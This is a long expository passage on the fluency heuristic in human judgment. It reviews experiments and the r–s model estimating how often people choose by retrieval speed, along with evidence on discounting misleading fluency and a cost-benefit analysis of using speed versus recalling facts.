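The fluency heuristic can be right fairly often even if nobody uses it. When Hertwig and colleagues asked students which of two names they had responded to faster, the students could at least tell in about 76 per cent of pairs with a noticeable difference in response time. Accuracy was similar for cities (78 per cent), companies (77) and music artists (74).

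However, the experimenters had asked these students about retrieval speed. People who can judge speed when asked may still ignore it when judging population.

### Choices that match the rule

In their third study, Hertwig and colleagues asked 80 students in Berlin about size and success. Each student compared 59 pairs of American cities, 46 pairs of German companies and 51 pairs of music artists, and no name appeared in more than one pair. Half took the recognition test before the comparisons and half after. The order made no significant difference to how often their choices matched the heuristic.

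Some of these matches are coincidence. For cities, the students were right in 71 per cent of pairs and fluency validity was .67, so the expected coincidental agreement is .71 × .67 + .29 × .33 = .57. Hertwig and colleagues calculated this separately for each student and found an average of .59.

| | Choices that matched the faster name | Expected by coincidence | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
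| Cities | 74% | 59% | 16 points |
| Companies | 63% | 53% | 11 points |
| Music artists | 68% | 52% | 15 points |

(The excess is an average of individual differences, so rounding puts it a point away from the difference between the other two columns.)

Students' choices matched the heuristic more often when the gap in recognition latency was larger. For cities, students chose the name they recognised faster in 77 per cent of the pairs with larger gaps and 62 per cent of the others. Individual rates ranged from 30 to 100 per cent, but the heuristic applied to only about 14 pairs of cities per student. With so few pairs, chance alone would spread the rates widely, so the range is weak evidence about whether some students followed the rule and others did not.

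People also took longer to choose the name they retrieved more slowly, by about half a standard deviation for each type of name. Hertwig and colleagues had predicted this, because anyone who isn't guessing must first recall a fact that favours that name.

People who use facts could also make quick choices in line with the fluency heuristic, because decisions are easier when all the information points the same way. Such choices therefore don't prove that people ignored everything except retrieval speed. In *Use of the familiarity difference cue in inferential judgments*, Xu, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2017) found that people who knew something about the cities chose faster when their knowledge agreed with a simple cue than when it conflicted with one. They also cite work by Glöckner and Betsch in which extra information sped up decisions if it agreed with the information people already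 had.

The excess of 11 to 16 points has the same weakness, because the correction removes only the agreement that would arise if knowledge and speed were unrelated. A student who chooses Chicago over Tulsa because of its busy airport will probably also recognise Chicago's name faster than Tulsa's.

### Separating speed from knowledge

In *Fluent, fast, and frugal?*, Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl (2011) proposed the r–s model, a statistical model that estimates how often people choose by retrieval speed alone. It is a multinomial processing tree. Castela explains that each branch of such a tree represents a sequence of unobserved mental steps leading to an observable response, and each parameter is the probability of one step.

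The model relies on the pairs in which the name retrieved faster belongs to the smaller city. A person who chooses by speed alone gets every one of these pairs wrong and all the others right. The model uses the same accuracy for knowledge in both kinds of pair.

Suppose a person compares 100pairs of cities, recognises both names in each pair, and retrieves one noticeably faster than the other. The faster name is the right answer in 60 pairs. The person chooses by speed alone in 20 pairs and uses knowledge in the other 80, where it is right 70 per cent of the time.

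| | Faster name is right (60 pairs) | Faster name is wrong (40 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Right because of speed | 20% | 0% |
| Right because of knowledge | 56% | 56% |
| Right in total | 76% | 56% |

Knowledge adds the same 56 per cent to both columns (.80 × .70), so subtracting one total from the other leaves .20, the use of speed. Dividing .56 by the remaining .80 recovers the knowledge validity, .70. Although this person goes by speed alone in only a fifth of pairs, the choices match the faster name in 63 per cent of them, the same accordance as for the companies in Berlin.

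The full model has four branches, one for each kind of pair. The last column of the table shows the estimates from Schwikert and Curran's first experiment, in which 48 participants in Colorado compared American cities and countries.

| Kind of pair | What the person does in the model | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Both recognised, gap below 100 ms | Uses knowledge, which is right with probability b₁ | b₁ = .66 |
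| Both recognised, larger gap | With probability s, goes by speed alone, which is right with probability c. Otherwise uses knowledge, which is right with probability b₂ | s = .16, c = .59, b₂ = .68 |
| One recognised | With probability r, goes by recognition alone, which is right with probability a. Otherwise uses knowledge, which is right with probability b₃ | r = .76, a = .76, b₃ = .67 |
| Neither recognised | Guesses, and is right with probability g | g = .56 |

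A ninth parameter, p, is the share of recognised pairs with a gap too small to notice, and its value was .30. The researchers set b₃ to the average of b₁ and b₂, weighted by how common each kind of recognised pair is, instead of estimating it separately.

The estimate of s in the table comes from 10,106 choices. Participants chose correctly in 4,406 (73.5 per cent) of the 5,992 pairs where the faster name was right, and in 2,373 (57.7 per cent) of the 4,114 pairs where it was wrong. The difference is 15.8 percentage points, so s is .16.

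The same counts show why people's accuracy when they reject the faster name is a poor measure of their knowledge. Participants in Colorado were right in 60 per cent of these pairs, although their knowledge validity was .68 as estimated by the model. People who use knowledge reject the faster name when it is wrong, but also when they make a mistake, and the mistakes lower the figure. Hertwig and colleagues used this measure for the Berlin students and found 59 per cent for cities, 47 for companies and 52 for music artists. They inferred that speed could be about as accurate as knowledge, though they warned that the set of pairs was selective. The model suggests that the students' knowledge was better than these figures imply.

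### About one pair in five

According to Pohl and colleagues, Hilbig and colleagues found an average s of .23. In their data, people chose the faster name in 63 per cent of the pairs. Hilbig and colleagues also raised the minimum gap in retrieval time in steps up to 1,000 ms, in case people trust only large differences, but the estimate never exceeded .31. In Schwikert and Curran's second experiment, s was .21, and people chose the faster name in 62 per cent of the pairs.

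An average of about one in five could mean that everyone uses speed now and then, or that a few people use it often. Xu and colleagues report that most participants in the 2011 analysis never went by speed alone. In Schwikert and Curran's second experiment, no student's estimate exceeded .38. It is unclear how use is spread across people, but neither analysis gives evidence that many people rely on speed most of the time.

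The Berlin study may be an exception to the low average. The averages reported by Hertwig and colleagues imply that students chose correctly in about 84 per cent of city pairs when the name they retrieved faster was the right answer, and in about 46 per cent when it was not. The difference suggests that use of the heuristic was about .38. The same calculation gives about .24 for companies and .35 for music artists. These figures are rough because they combine averages across students instead of counts of choices, but two of the three are above nearly all the overall estimates critics have published.

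How often people choose by retrieval speed alone also seems to depend on who is making the comparison. For American cities, three data sets from Mannheim gave estimates of .26, .36 and .31 when each name first appeared. The estimate for participants in Colorado, who were comparing cities in their own country, was .16. People presumably know less about foreign cities and may rely on speed more often when comparing them. The procedures also differed, however. In Colorado, participants saw the names one after the other for two seconds each before choosing, which may have made a difference of a few hundred milliseconds in retrieval time seem less relevant.

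### Two suspected biases

Pohl and colleagues worried that the way researchers usually run these experiments distorts the estimates, and reanalysed 21 data sets to find out.

One concern was that giving the recognition test after the comparisons could make people seem to rely on retrieval speed more than they do, because that order leaves mainly the pairs with the largest gaps in speed.

Seventeen of the data sets included both task orders. Estimated use of the heuristic averaged .19 when the recognition test came first and .22 when it came last. Twelve sets showed no significant difference, while in the other five, use was significantly higher with the late test, as Pohl and colleagues had suspected. The late test may therefore inflate the estimate, but only by about three percentage points.

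The other concern was that repetition could have the opposite effect and lower the estimate of how often people use the heuristic. Many experiments present every possible pair of 20 or 25 names, so participants see each name 19 or 24 times. As they get faster at retrieving all the names, the differences in speed may become too small to notice, but the researcher still counts the pairs as ones to which the heuristic applies. Participants may also form a ranking of the whole set and use that instead of retrieval speed.

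Across the 21 data sets, use of the heuristic averaged .23 when names first appeared and .20 when they last appeared. Only two sets showed a significant drop, both from .33 to zero. Each had fewer than 25 participants, and each estimate drew on only about ten pairs per person, so chance could have contributed a great deal to these drops. The total number of presentations made no obvious difference either.

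Pohl and colleagues suggest that a few dozen more encounters with a name are too few to matter. A German student may have heard of San Francisco several thousand times and of San Antonio a few hundred times. Seeing each name 24 more times in a laboratory barely changes that difference.

Individual estimates vary considerably around the averages. When the recognition test came first, they ranged from zero to .30. The zero came from a data set in which people judged which of two celebrities was older, and retrieval speed is a poor guide to age.

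### When the model fits and when it does not

The r–s model failed to fit seven of the 17 data sets in the analysis of task order and two of the 21 in the analysis of repetition. Pohl and colleagues report that leaving these sets out does not change their conclusions. Their figures support this, since without the seven, average use is .19 with the early recognition test and .24 with the late one.

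Sample size explains part of the misfit. Most of the seven sets contained between 14,000 and 26,000 choices, enough for a statistical test to detect small departures from the model. The repetition analysis used only the first and last appearance of each name, so it had fewer choices and less power to reject the model.

But even a good fit provides little support for the estimate of s. In each data set, the model has eight free parameters to reproduce nine independent proportions, so the fit tests only one prediction. That prediction comes from the assumption about b₃, that knowledge is as accurate when a person recognises one name as when they recognise both. For recognised pairs with a noticeable gap, there are three proportions and three parameters, s, c and b₂. These parameters can reproduce almost any result exactly, as long as people are right at least as often when the faster name is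 right as when it is wrong. The model attributes some choices to speed, but the fit cannot show whether people made those choices in some other way.

Knowledge could produce such choices if it tends to favour the faster name. The person described earlier has facts about 16 of 30 recognised cities and never uses speed. In 51 per cent of pairs, they know something about only one city and choose it. That city has the faster name in 75 per cent of these pairs. If this is equally common whether the faster name is right or wrong, the person is right in 75 per cent of these pairs when the faster name is right and 25 per cent when it is wrong, a difference of .50. In the remaining pairs, where the person uses facts about both cities or guesses, accuracy does not differ between the two cases. Across all pairs, the model would give s = .51 × .50, or about .26, even though the person never uses speed.

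People behave somewhat like this invented example. When students in Schwikert and Curran's second experiment remembered details about only one of two recognised places, they chose that place 77 per cent of the time. When they remembered three or more details about one place and only one or two about the other, they chose the first 70 per cent of the time. These preferences are stronger than the 62 per cent preference for the place whose name they recognised faster, but the percentages come from overlapping sets of pairs, so a statistical test cannot compare them directly.

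Schwikert and Curran used a regression to predict choices from both retrieval speed and the number of details. Each improved the predictions even after controlling for the other. Among pairs with details about only one place, the effect of speed was slightly smaller but still present. This separate effect of speed might come from a feeling of speed, or from something else that accompanies speed, such as how well known the place seems.

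### Pairs without facts

When people recognise both names in a pair but know nothing else about them, they cannot choose by facts, so these pairs should give the cleanest estimates of how often people choose by retrieval speed. They also allow a test of Marewski and Schooler's suggestion that people mainly go by speed in such pairs. If people always chose by speed in these pairs and never in others, use of the fluency heuristic would be near 100 per cent in these pairs and zero elsewhere.

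Schwikert and Curran found nothing like this.

| What the student remembered | Estimated use of speed alone |
|---|---|
| Details about one place only | 28% |
| Details about both places | 17% |
| No details about either place | 16% |

The students used the heuristic least (16 per cent) when they knew no details about either place, and most (28 per cent) when they knew details about one. The 28 per cent may partly reflect a preference for the place they knew more about, as in the invented example. That preference cannot explain the 16 per cent, which is low because the students chose the faster name, as the heuristic predicts, in only 55 per cent of all merely recognised pairs.

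Marewski and Schooler had reported a much higher accordance rate, 73 per cent, for merely recognised pairs. But that figure was for the pairs in which people were most likely to notice the difference in retrieval speed. When the difference was hard to notice, their figure was similar to Schwikert and Curran's. Both results could therefore be right if people who know no facts about the items go by speed only when the difference is obvious. Even then, an accordance rate of 73 per cent does not show how many choices came from speed alone.

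The Colorado result counts against at least the simple version of the niche account, in which people choose by retrieval speed whenever they recognise both names, know no facts about either, and the retrieval times differ by more than 100 ms. It is weaker evidence against a version limited to large differences, because Schwikert and Curran did not estimate use of the heuristic separately for merely recognised pairs with large and small differences.

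### Brain recordings

Volz and colleagues looked for signs of the heuristic in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, while people compared cities. For choices that they attributed to the fluency heuristic, they found activity in the claustrum, a thin sheet of nerve cells deep in each half of the brain. They suggested that this activity reflects the experience of fluency.

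This evidence is indirect. Activity in a brain region identifies a particular experience only if the region is active during that experience and rarely during others. People may also know more or less about the cities when their choices are consistent with the heuristic than when they are not, and a brain scan does not control for that difference.

Schwikert and Curran used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity millisecond by millisecond through electrodes on the scalp. They looked for two signals that memory researchers have linked to different processes. One appears towards the front of the head 300 to 500 ms after a person sees a word and tends to be stronger for familiar words. The other appears towards the back of the head 500 to 800 ms after the person sees the word and tends to be stronger when they recall details.

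When participants recognised only one of the two names, only the front signal differed between the names. When they recognised both and the latencies differed by more than 400 ms, the back signal was stronger for the name with the shorter latency, while the front signal was about the same for both. With smaller gaps, neither signal differed. Schwikert and Curran concluded that people choosing between two recognised places often rely on what they recall about them.

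The recordings support half of this conclusion. They suggest that names retrieved faster bring more details to mind, as students reported in the second experiment. But the signals were recorded while participants were reading each name, before they had to choose, so they don't show whether those details affected the choice. Someone can recall that a city has a famous bridge and still choose the other city, or choose the city with the bridge for another reason.

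One result does tie recall to the choice. The main analysis covered only choices of the faster name. Schwikert and Curran also analysed choices of the slower name, for participants who had made enough of them, and found no difference between the two names in either signal. If recall had nothing to do with the choice, the faster name should have produced a stronger back signal whichever name they chose. However, this second analysis had fewer participants and could easily have missed a real difference.

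Neither study allows an estimate of how often people choose by speed. That would require a signal that appears when a person goes by speed and is absent when the person goes by facts, and no one has identified one. Schwikert and Curran warn against inferring a mental process from a brain signal alone, which is partly why they ran the second experiment. The estimates of .16 and .21 come from participants' choices, not from the recordings.

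### Felt speed and measured speed

A defender of the heuristic can reply that people go by how quickly a name seems to come to mind, but researchers measure how quickly they press a key. If these two speeds often rank the names differently, the r–s model will underestimate how often people use the heuristic.

Hertwig and colleagues' test of whether students could tell their latencies apart suggests how large this error is. Suppose the name that feels faster to retrieve is also the one measured as faster in 76 per cent of pairs, and a person always chooses the name that feels faster. The person is then right 76 per cent of the time when the name measured as faster is the right answer, and 24 per cent of the time when it is the wrong answer. The model subtracts the second figure from the first and estimates a use of .52, although the true use is 1. With the same error, an estimate of .20 would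 correspond to a true use of .20/.52, or .38.

The error could be larger than this. The students judged their speed immediately after responding, whereas in most experiments people take the recognition test before or after a few hundred comparisons. A name that seemed slow in the test may come to mind quickly when it appears in a particular pair. But the invented person who always preferred the better-known city received an estimate of .26 without ever using speed. The published figure of about one in five could therefore be too high or too low. It is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost nothing to about two in five.

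Evidence from other kinds of fluency is mixed on which measure is better. Pohl and colleagues describe experiments in which Reber, Wurtz and Zimmermann (2004) split the time it takes to perceive something into two stages. The two stages together predicted how easy the task felt, but neither did so alone. Recognition latency might similarly capture only part of what people feel. But the objective measure was more useful in another study that Pohl and colleagues cite. Sanchez and Jaeger (2015) made texts harder to read and found that reading times were related to the effects on people's judgments, while ratings of difficulty were not.

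Xu and colleagues used ratings of familiarity instead of latencies. They asked people to rate how familiar large and small cities in Ohio and invented cities were, then replaced differences in speed in the r–s model with differences in rated familiarity. They concluded that people ignored further knowledge in a substantial number of the pairs where one city was more familiar. This extends the case for simple choices based on memory, but it is not a new estimate of the fluency heuristic. A person may rate a city as familiar because they know many things about it, so familiarity is at least as hard to separate from knowledge as speed is. Xu and colleagues also describe a study by Honda and others in which a model based on knowledge predicted choices between two recognised cities better than a model based on familiarity.

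A better test would measure felt speed during the comparisons. Researchers could show people two city names and ask which city is larger on a random half of the trials, and which name came to mind first on the other half. They should ask only one question about each pair, because people who have just chosen a city may say its name came first to justify the choice. In a separate session, participants would list what they know about each city. The researchers could then estimate use of the fluency heuristic from only the pairs in which a participant merely recognised both cities, with felt speed in place of latency.

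If use of the heuristic in these pairs rose from 16 per cent to 40 or 50 per cent, poor measurement would be the main reason for the low estimates. If it stayed near 16 per cent when people clearly felt that they had recognised one name first, they would seldom be using the heuristic even when they had nothing better to go on. A result in between would be harder to interpret, because people could still be choosing some cities because they were more certain of having heard of them.

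Researchers can also make some city names faster to retrieve without telling people anything about the cities, as Hertwig and colleagues did in their fourth study. If people then choose those cities more often, differences in factual knowledge cannot be the reason.

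## Whether people stop relying on retrieval speed when it misleads

A name can come to mind quickly for reasons unrelated to size or success. Hertwig and colleagues mention recent encounters and advertising. Companies pay large sums to make people recognise their product names quickly, but the product whose name people recognise fastest need not be the best. News and gossip can mislead in the same way. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people thought homicide caused more deaths than suicide. Suicide caused about twice as many, but people probably hear more about murders.

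The ACT-R equations give an estimate of how long such a distortion might last. If a person has come across two company names every tenth day for 1,000 days, each name takes about 250 ms to retrieve. Seeing one of the names one extra time yesterday would speed up its retrieval by about 35 ms, too little to notice. Seeing it in an advertisement every day for the past week would speed it up by about 100 ms, just enough to notice. Three months after the advertisements stopped, the difference would have shrunk to about 25 ms.

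Unkelbach and Greifeneder propose that fluency affects a judgment only if a person experiences it, attributes it to something relevant to the judgment, and interprets it as a sign of one answer. So the advertisements might not influence a person who doesn't notice the difference in speed, who remembers the advertisements, or who knows that well-known companies do no better on the criterion.

### Unknown names that seem famous

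The false-fame effect is the classic demonstration that people can mistake the familiarity of a recently read name for fame. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) had 64 students read a list of names aloud. Half the names belonged to moderately famous people, such as Christopher Wren, and half to unknown people, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. The students then judged whether the names on a second list were famous. They called 25 per cent of the unknown names famous if they had read them earlier, and about 13 per cent if they had not.

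Half the students had to listen for runs of three odd digits while reading the first list. This made their memory of the list much worse but did not change the effect on their judgments of fame.

In two further experiments, the first list contained only unknown names, and the experimenters told the students so. Anyone who remembered reading a name on that list could therefore be certain it was not famous.

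| Unknown names that students called famous | Read earlier | New |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, no distraction | 19% | 31% |
| Second experiment, distracted while reading | 27% | 17% |
| Third experiment, no distraction | 13% | 18% |
| Third experiment, distracted while judging | 28% | 14% |

Students who could concentrate were more likely to reject names they had read earlier than new names. Distracted students were more likely to reject the new names, even when they were distracted only while judging. Checking where a name comes from seems to take attention, and people can fail to do it even when they would have remembered the answer.

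Concentrating did not necessarily make the old names feel less familiar to the students. Jacoby and colleagues estimated how often students called a name famous when they did not recognise it from the first list. Having read the name earlier raised this rate by 20 percentage points, whether or not the students were distracted. Concentration therefore helped students reject the names they remembered reading, but not the old names they failed to recognise.

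Delay can have the same effect as distraction, according to related experiments that Jacoby and colleagues cite. This matters for advertising, because a name may still come to mind quickly after people have forgotten seeing it advertised.

Fame is an unusually favourable case for such an effect because a famous name is by definition one that many people have come across, whereas population is less closely tied to familiarity. The students also judged names one at a time, and the experiments measured their judgments of fame, not how fast they retrieved each name.

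### Counting syllables

In their fourth study, Hertwig and colleagues produced a similar effect in paired comparisons. They chose 68 cities from around the world that at least two thirds of an earlier group had recognised, though not especially quickly. They arranged these in 34 pairs for each of 50 students in Basel. The students first saw 134 city names, including one from each pair, and indicated whether each name had an odd or even number of syllables. After a one-minute break, they judged which city in each pair had more inhabitants.

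In 55 per cent of the pairs, the students chose the city whose syllables they had counted. Twenty-eight students chose that city more than half the time, and 14 chose it less than half the time. A rate of 55 per cent would be expected if counting decided the choice in about one pair in ten and made no difference in the rest (.10 + .90 × .50 = .55).

Counting the syllables in a city's name taught the students nothing about its size, but it made them more likely to judge that city the larger of a pair. For every student who counted the syllables in one city's name, another counted those in the other's, so facts about the cities cannot explain the result.

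It is less clear that speed was the cause. Counting syllables may also have made students more certain they had heard of a city, particularly because the researchers had excluded the names people recognise fastest. If so, the memory state heuristic would predict the same preference. The students could also have weighed a feeling of familiarity along with what they knew, so the result doesn't show that anyone chose by speed alone.

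The extra encounter added to the fluency that the names already had. Without it, in about 55 per cent of pairs students would have chosen the city that an earlier group had recognised faster. When they had counted the syllables in that city's name, they chose it in 60 per cent of pairs. When they had counted the syllables in the slower city's name, they chose the slower city in 49 per cent of pairs instead of 45. A few seconds of attention to a name therefore cancelled most of the advantage that the other name had built up over years.

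Hertwig and colleagues call the counting task a drop in the ocean compared with a lifetime of exposure, so they consider the effect respectable. But ACT-R weights recent encounters heavily. For a name that takes 250 ms to retrieve, one more encounter ten minutes ago would shorten the time by more than 150 ms, which a person should notice. If ACT-R's equation is accurate over such short delays, 55 per cent is a rather weak response.

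### Knowing why a name came quickly

At the end of the study, the students indicated which of the 68 cities had been in the counting task. Hertwig and colleagues scored their memory on a scale where .50 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the average was .66. Students who remembered better tended to be less influenced by the counting. The fitted line has a slope of −.31, so a student whose memory score was one standard deviation (.08) above average would choose the counted cities about 2.5 percentage points less often than a student with an average score.

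We would expect this if people discount fluency when they know it comes from the experiment. But the evidence is weak. The p value was .06 in a one-tailed test, which counts only a slope in the predicted direction, and would be about .12 in a two-tailed test. The researchers also didn't control how well the students remembered the task. Students with good memories may know more about cities and so need fluency less. Pohl and colleagues suggest that discounting may explain why repeating names in an experiment has so little effect, but they call this a conjecture.

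Experiments on the availability heuristic provide better evidence. In *The availability heuristic revisited*, Wänke, Schwarz and Bless (1995) led 28 students to believe that something irrelevant was making examples easier or harder to recall. The students gave the lowest estimates of frequency when they thought it was making recall easier, and the highest when they thought it was making recall harder. They apparently corrected for the influence they believed it had.

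People can also make such corrections without a hint from the experimenter. Oppenheimer found in *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* (2004) that people stop inferring that a surname is common from how easily it comes to mind if the name is their own or belongs to someone famous. In both cases, the ease has another obvious explanation. The same may apply to Roswell, since someone who has heard of it only because of a supposed UFO crash has good reason not to conclude that it is a large city.

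In four studies by Menon and Raghubir (2003), however, ease of retrieval still influenced judgments after people had reason to discredit it. They conclude that people use it without intention, awareness or effort. Unkelbach and Stahl disagree in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*. In their experiments on whether statements seem true, repetition automatically made statements easier to process, but people did not interpret or use that ease automatically.

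Both conclusions may be too general. People seem to discount fluency fairly well when they have a clear explanation for it at the moment they choose. A single advertisement or headline rarely provides one. Someone who has seen a company's name in thirty places over a year cannot tell how much of their retrieval speed comes from the company's size and how much from its marketing.

### Larger gaps, better answers

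To discount retrieval speed, a person must know something about its source. Hertwig and colleagues argue that the fluency heuristic has another safeguard that doesn't require this knowledge. The students in Berlin chose the city they retrieved faster more often when the difference in retrieval time was larger, and the faster city was also more often the correct answer in those pairs.

| Pairs of cities | Choices that matched the faster name | Fluency validity |
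|---|---|---|
| Smaller gaps | 62% | .56 |
| Larger gaps | 77% | .69 |

This pattern could mean that people have some sense of how reliable retrieval speed is as a cue for a given pair. But it could also occur if people have trouble noticing small differences in speed, and those differences happen to be less informative.

The second explanation accounts for a good part of the pattern. When Hertwig and colleagues asked other students which of two city names they had responded to faster, the students were right in 72 per cent of pairs with smaller gaps and 84 per cent of those with larger ones. If people chose the name that felt faster in 85 per cent of pairs, whatever the size of the gap, their choices would match the measured speed in 65 per cent of pairs with smaller gaps and 74 per cent of those with larger ones. This increase is a little over half of the one observed. Factual knowledge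 could account for the rest, because a large gap often separates a city that people know a lot about from one they know little about.

The results for companies and music artists also favour this explanation. For cities, speed was much more accurate in pairs with larger gaps, but for the other two groups it was hardly more accurate. If people adjusted to this accuracy, larger gaps should have affected their choices much more for cities, but the effect was about equally strong in all three groups. Students also followed speed more for music artists than for companies, although it was slightly less accurate overall for artists.

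This kind of protection keeps people from using speed, but only when two names come to mind almost equally fast. Advertising widens the gap by making one name come to mind faster. A person would then notice the difference more easily and be more inclined to follow it, even though it is misleading.

### Who is more successful, and who is older

Two of the data sets that Pohl and colleagues reanalysed have about the same gaps but differ in how useful speed is. Both used 25 names from the same list of 100 successful celebrities. In one, 44 people judged which of two celebrities was more successful, and in the other, 48 people judged which was older.

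Among people judging success, the estimated use of speed alone was .25 when the recognition test came first and .22 when it came last. Among people judging age, it was zero in both orders. Differences in speed too small to notice cannot explain the zero, because when the recognition test came first, recognition times for two familiar names differed by an average of 500 ms for people judging age and 464 ms for people judging success.

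People didn't need practice to ignore speed either, since its estimated effect on age judgments was already zero the first time each name appeared. They presumably knew beforehand that being well known has little to do with being old.

However, the statistical model fitted the age data very badly. Its measure of misfit was 97.6, compared with 2.7 for success, and anything above about 6 counts as a significant departure. One possible reason is that people used speed in reverse. They may have assumed that the celebrities they recognised fastest were young, and so often chosen the slower name. Because the estimate cannot fall below zero, the model would then return zero and fit poorly. Using speed this way would still be sensible if fast names tended to belong to younger celebrities, but Pohl and colleagues do not report the validity of speed for age separately.

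A preference for the better-known person could also explain the contrast. As with cities, this preference can look like reliance on retrieval speed when people judge success. It would disappear when they judge age, because knowing a lot about a singer is no reason to think the singer is older. Under either explanation, people seem to consider whether fame is relevant to the question before letting it influence their answer.

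### Learning that easy means false

People can also learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. They normally judge a statement more likely to be true if it is easy to process, for example because its colour stands out from the background. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed that people learn this from experience, because true statements are repeated more often than false ones. He trained participants on high-contrast statements that were false and low-contrast statements that were true. Afterwards, they judged new statements less likely to be true if they were easy to read.

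*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes another of Unkelbach's experiments, in which participants learned from colour contrast that statements that were easier to read were more likely to be false. They then judged statements, some of which they had seen before, and took repetition as a sign of falsehood too. Unkelbach had already reported in *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* (2006) that people can learn to interpret fluency differently when judging whether they have seen something before.

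People can evidently tell different kinds of fluency apart, so what they learn about contrast does not always transfer to repetition. Silva and others repeated the training in 2016 but varied contrast and repetition together in the test. This time, participants reversed the meaning of contrast only, and still took repetition as a sign of truth. Vogel and colleagues later showed that repeating a statement's content affects judgments of truth more than judgments of beauty, while colour contrast affects judgments of beauty more.

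Unkelbach's result therefore applies less well to city names. Retrieval speed comes mainly from repeated encounters, so it is more like repetition than colour contrast. A person might easily learn to ignore how clearly a name is printed but still find it hard to ignore how often they have heard it.

In *When Fluency Signals Truth*, Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014) tested whether people learn how far to trust fluency, not just what it means. Eighty-eight students judged 56 obscure statements, such as one giving the date of a volcano's last eruption, and received feedback after each one. For half the students, statements whose contrast made them easy to read were always "true" and those whose contrast made them hard to read were always "false". For the others, the feedback was unrelated to the contrast.

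When contrast was a perfect guide, students followed it in 52 per cent of the first 28 statements and 58 per cent of the next 28. When it was useless, the figures were 48 and 46 per cent. In a later experiment, the difference persisted after the feedback stopped and the researchers switched to making statements hard to read by squeezing the letters together and turning the text upside down. Students who had learned that fluency was valid followed it in 61 per cent of cases, and the others in 47 per cent.

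People do learn whether to rely on fluency, but slowly. Even when the cue was always right, 28 rounds of feedback raised their use of it by only about six percentage points. Retrieval speed is a far less reliable cue, and feedback about it is rare, so people are unlikely to learn from feedback whether its validity is .56 or .69.

### Holding the gap constant

The evidence so far suggests that people distinguish questions where fame is relevant from questions where it isn't, but there is little sign that they judge the accuracy of retrieval speed more finely than that. Their choices agree with the heuristic more often when the gap in retrieval speed is larger, probably mostly because of how noticeable the gap is and what they know about the cities.

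Combining the syllable-counting study with the comparison of success and age would test this. Students would count the syllables in the name of one city in each pair, as students did in Basel. Half would then judge which city has more inhabitants, and half which lies at a higher altitude. Counting should speed up retrieval of the names equally in both groups, and it cannot change what anyone knows about the cities. If people respond to any difference in speed they notice, they should choose the counted city in about 55 per cent of pairs for both questions. If they consider whether speed is useful for the question, they should choose it in close to 50 per cent of pairs when judging altitude.

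Choices in Basel varied between students with a standard deviation of .13. With that much variation, the researchers would need a little over 100 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

Testing for finer adjustments would require training. Researchers could show people the names of several hundred invented companies, some much more often than others, then ask which of two companies makes more profit and give feedback on each answer. Each name would appear in only one pair, so nobody could learn a company's profits from the feedback. For one group, the name retrieved faster would be right in 80 per cent of pairs with small gaps in retrieval time and 50 per cent of pairs with large gaps. For the other group, the percentages would be reversed. Everyone would then judge new pairs without feedback.

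People often misjudge which name was faster when the gap is small. If they judged this correctly 72 per cent of the time, as students did for cities, the name that felt faster would still be right in about 63 per cent of the first group's small-gap pairs, so this group could still learn that speed is useful. If they then followed speed more often than the other group in new pairs with equally small gaps, they would be responding to how useful speed had been. If the groups did not differ even after several hundred rounds of feedback, it would be more likely that people use small differences less simply because they often fail to notice them.

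## When a small gain in accuracy makes the choice rational

Someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger can guess, choose the name they recognised faster, or try to recall facts about the cities. The best option depends on how accurate each one is, how much effort it takes, and how much the person values a right answer.

### What a right answer is worth

Let S, the stake, be the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. A guesser is right half the time. If v_f is fluency validity and c_f is the cost of noticing which name came first, going by speed is better than guessing when

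(v_f − .5) · S > c_f.

If v_k is knowledge validity and c_k is the cost of recalling facts, recalling them is better than going by speed when

(v_k − v_f) · S > c_k − c_f.

Suppose fluency validity is .58 and knowledge validity is .65, both close to the averages researchers have measured. Choosing the object recognised faster is then better than guessing if noticing the difference in speed takes effort equivalent to less than 8 per cent of the stake. Recalling facts is worthwhile only if the extra effort is equivalent to less than 7 per cent of the stake.

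To compare effort with money, suppose a person values their time at $20 an hour, or about 0.56 cents a second. Noticing which name came first takes 0.2 seconds. Recalling facts takes five seconds longer than that, and looking up the populations takes a minute longer. The table shows the expected winnings minus the cost of the time, in cents.

| | Stake of 10 cents | Stake of 60 cents | Stake of $5 |
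|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5.0 | 30.0 | 250.0 |
| Go by speed | 5.7 | 34.7 | 289.9 |
| Recall facts | 3.6 | 36.1 | 322.1 |
| Look it up | −23.4 | 26.6 | 466.6 |

For this person, going by speed is best when the stake is between about 1 and 40 cents, recalling facts is best from there up to about 87 cents, and looking up the answer is best above that. If the person cannot look it up, the seven extra points of accuracy from recalling facts instead of going by speed are worth 35 cents at a stake of $5, enough to justify about a minute of recall.

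People do not always find a fact when they search their memory. Suppose a search turns up a fact with a validity of .75 in 40 per cent of pairs, and in the rest the person chooses the city they recognise faster. They are right in .40 × .75 + .60 × .58 = 65 per cent of pairs, so searching adds the same seven points. If the search succeeded in only 10 per cent of pairs, it would add 1.7 points, and five seconds of searching would be worthwhile only for stakes above about $1.60. People who know little about the cities therefore have less reason to search for facts.

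These calculations assume that the person must choose one of the two options. Hertwig and colleagues remark that one would hesitate to pick mushrooms with an accuracy of .58 to .66, but could live comfortably by picking stocks. A mushroom picker can decline both. If a right choice gains G and a wrong one loses L, going by speed with an accuracy of .58 is better than declining only when .58 × G is more than .42 × L, so the loss must be less than 1.38 times the gain. The harm from eating a poisonous mushroom far exceeds that limit. With the same accuracy, an investor who stood to gain or lose the same amount on each choice would earn an average of 16 per cent of that amount per choice, before fees.

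The students in Hertwig and colleagues' Berlin study received €10 whatever they answered, so we can learn little from their choices about how people would respond to higher stakes. Researchers could vary the payment for each right answer from one cent to one euro and see whether people rely on speed less as the payment rises. If they don't, they are probably not weighing effort against accuracy as they should according to this calculation.

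### What it costs to use facts

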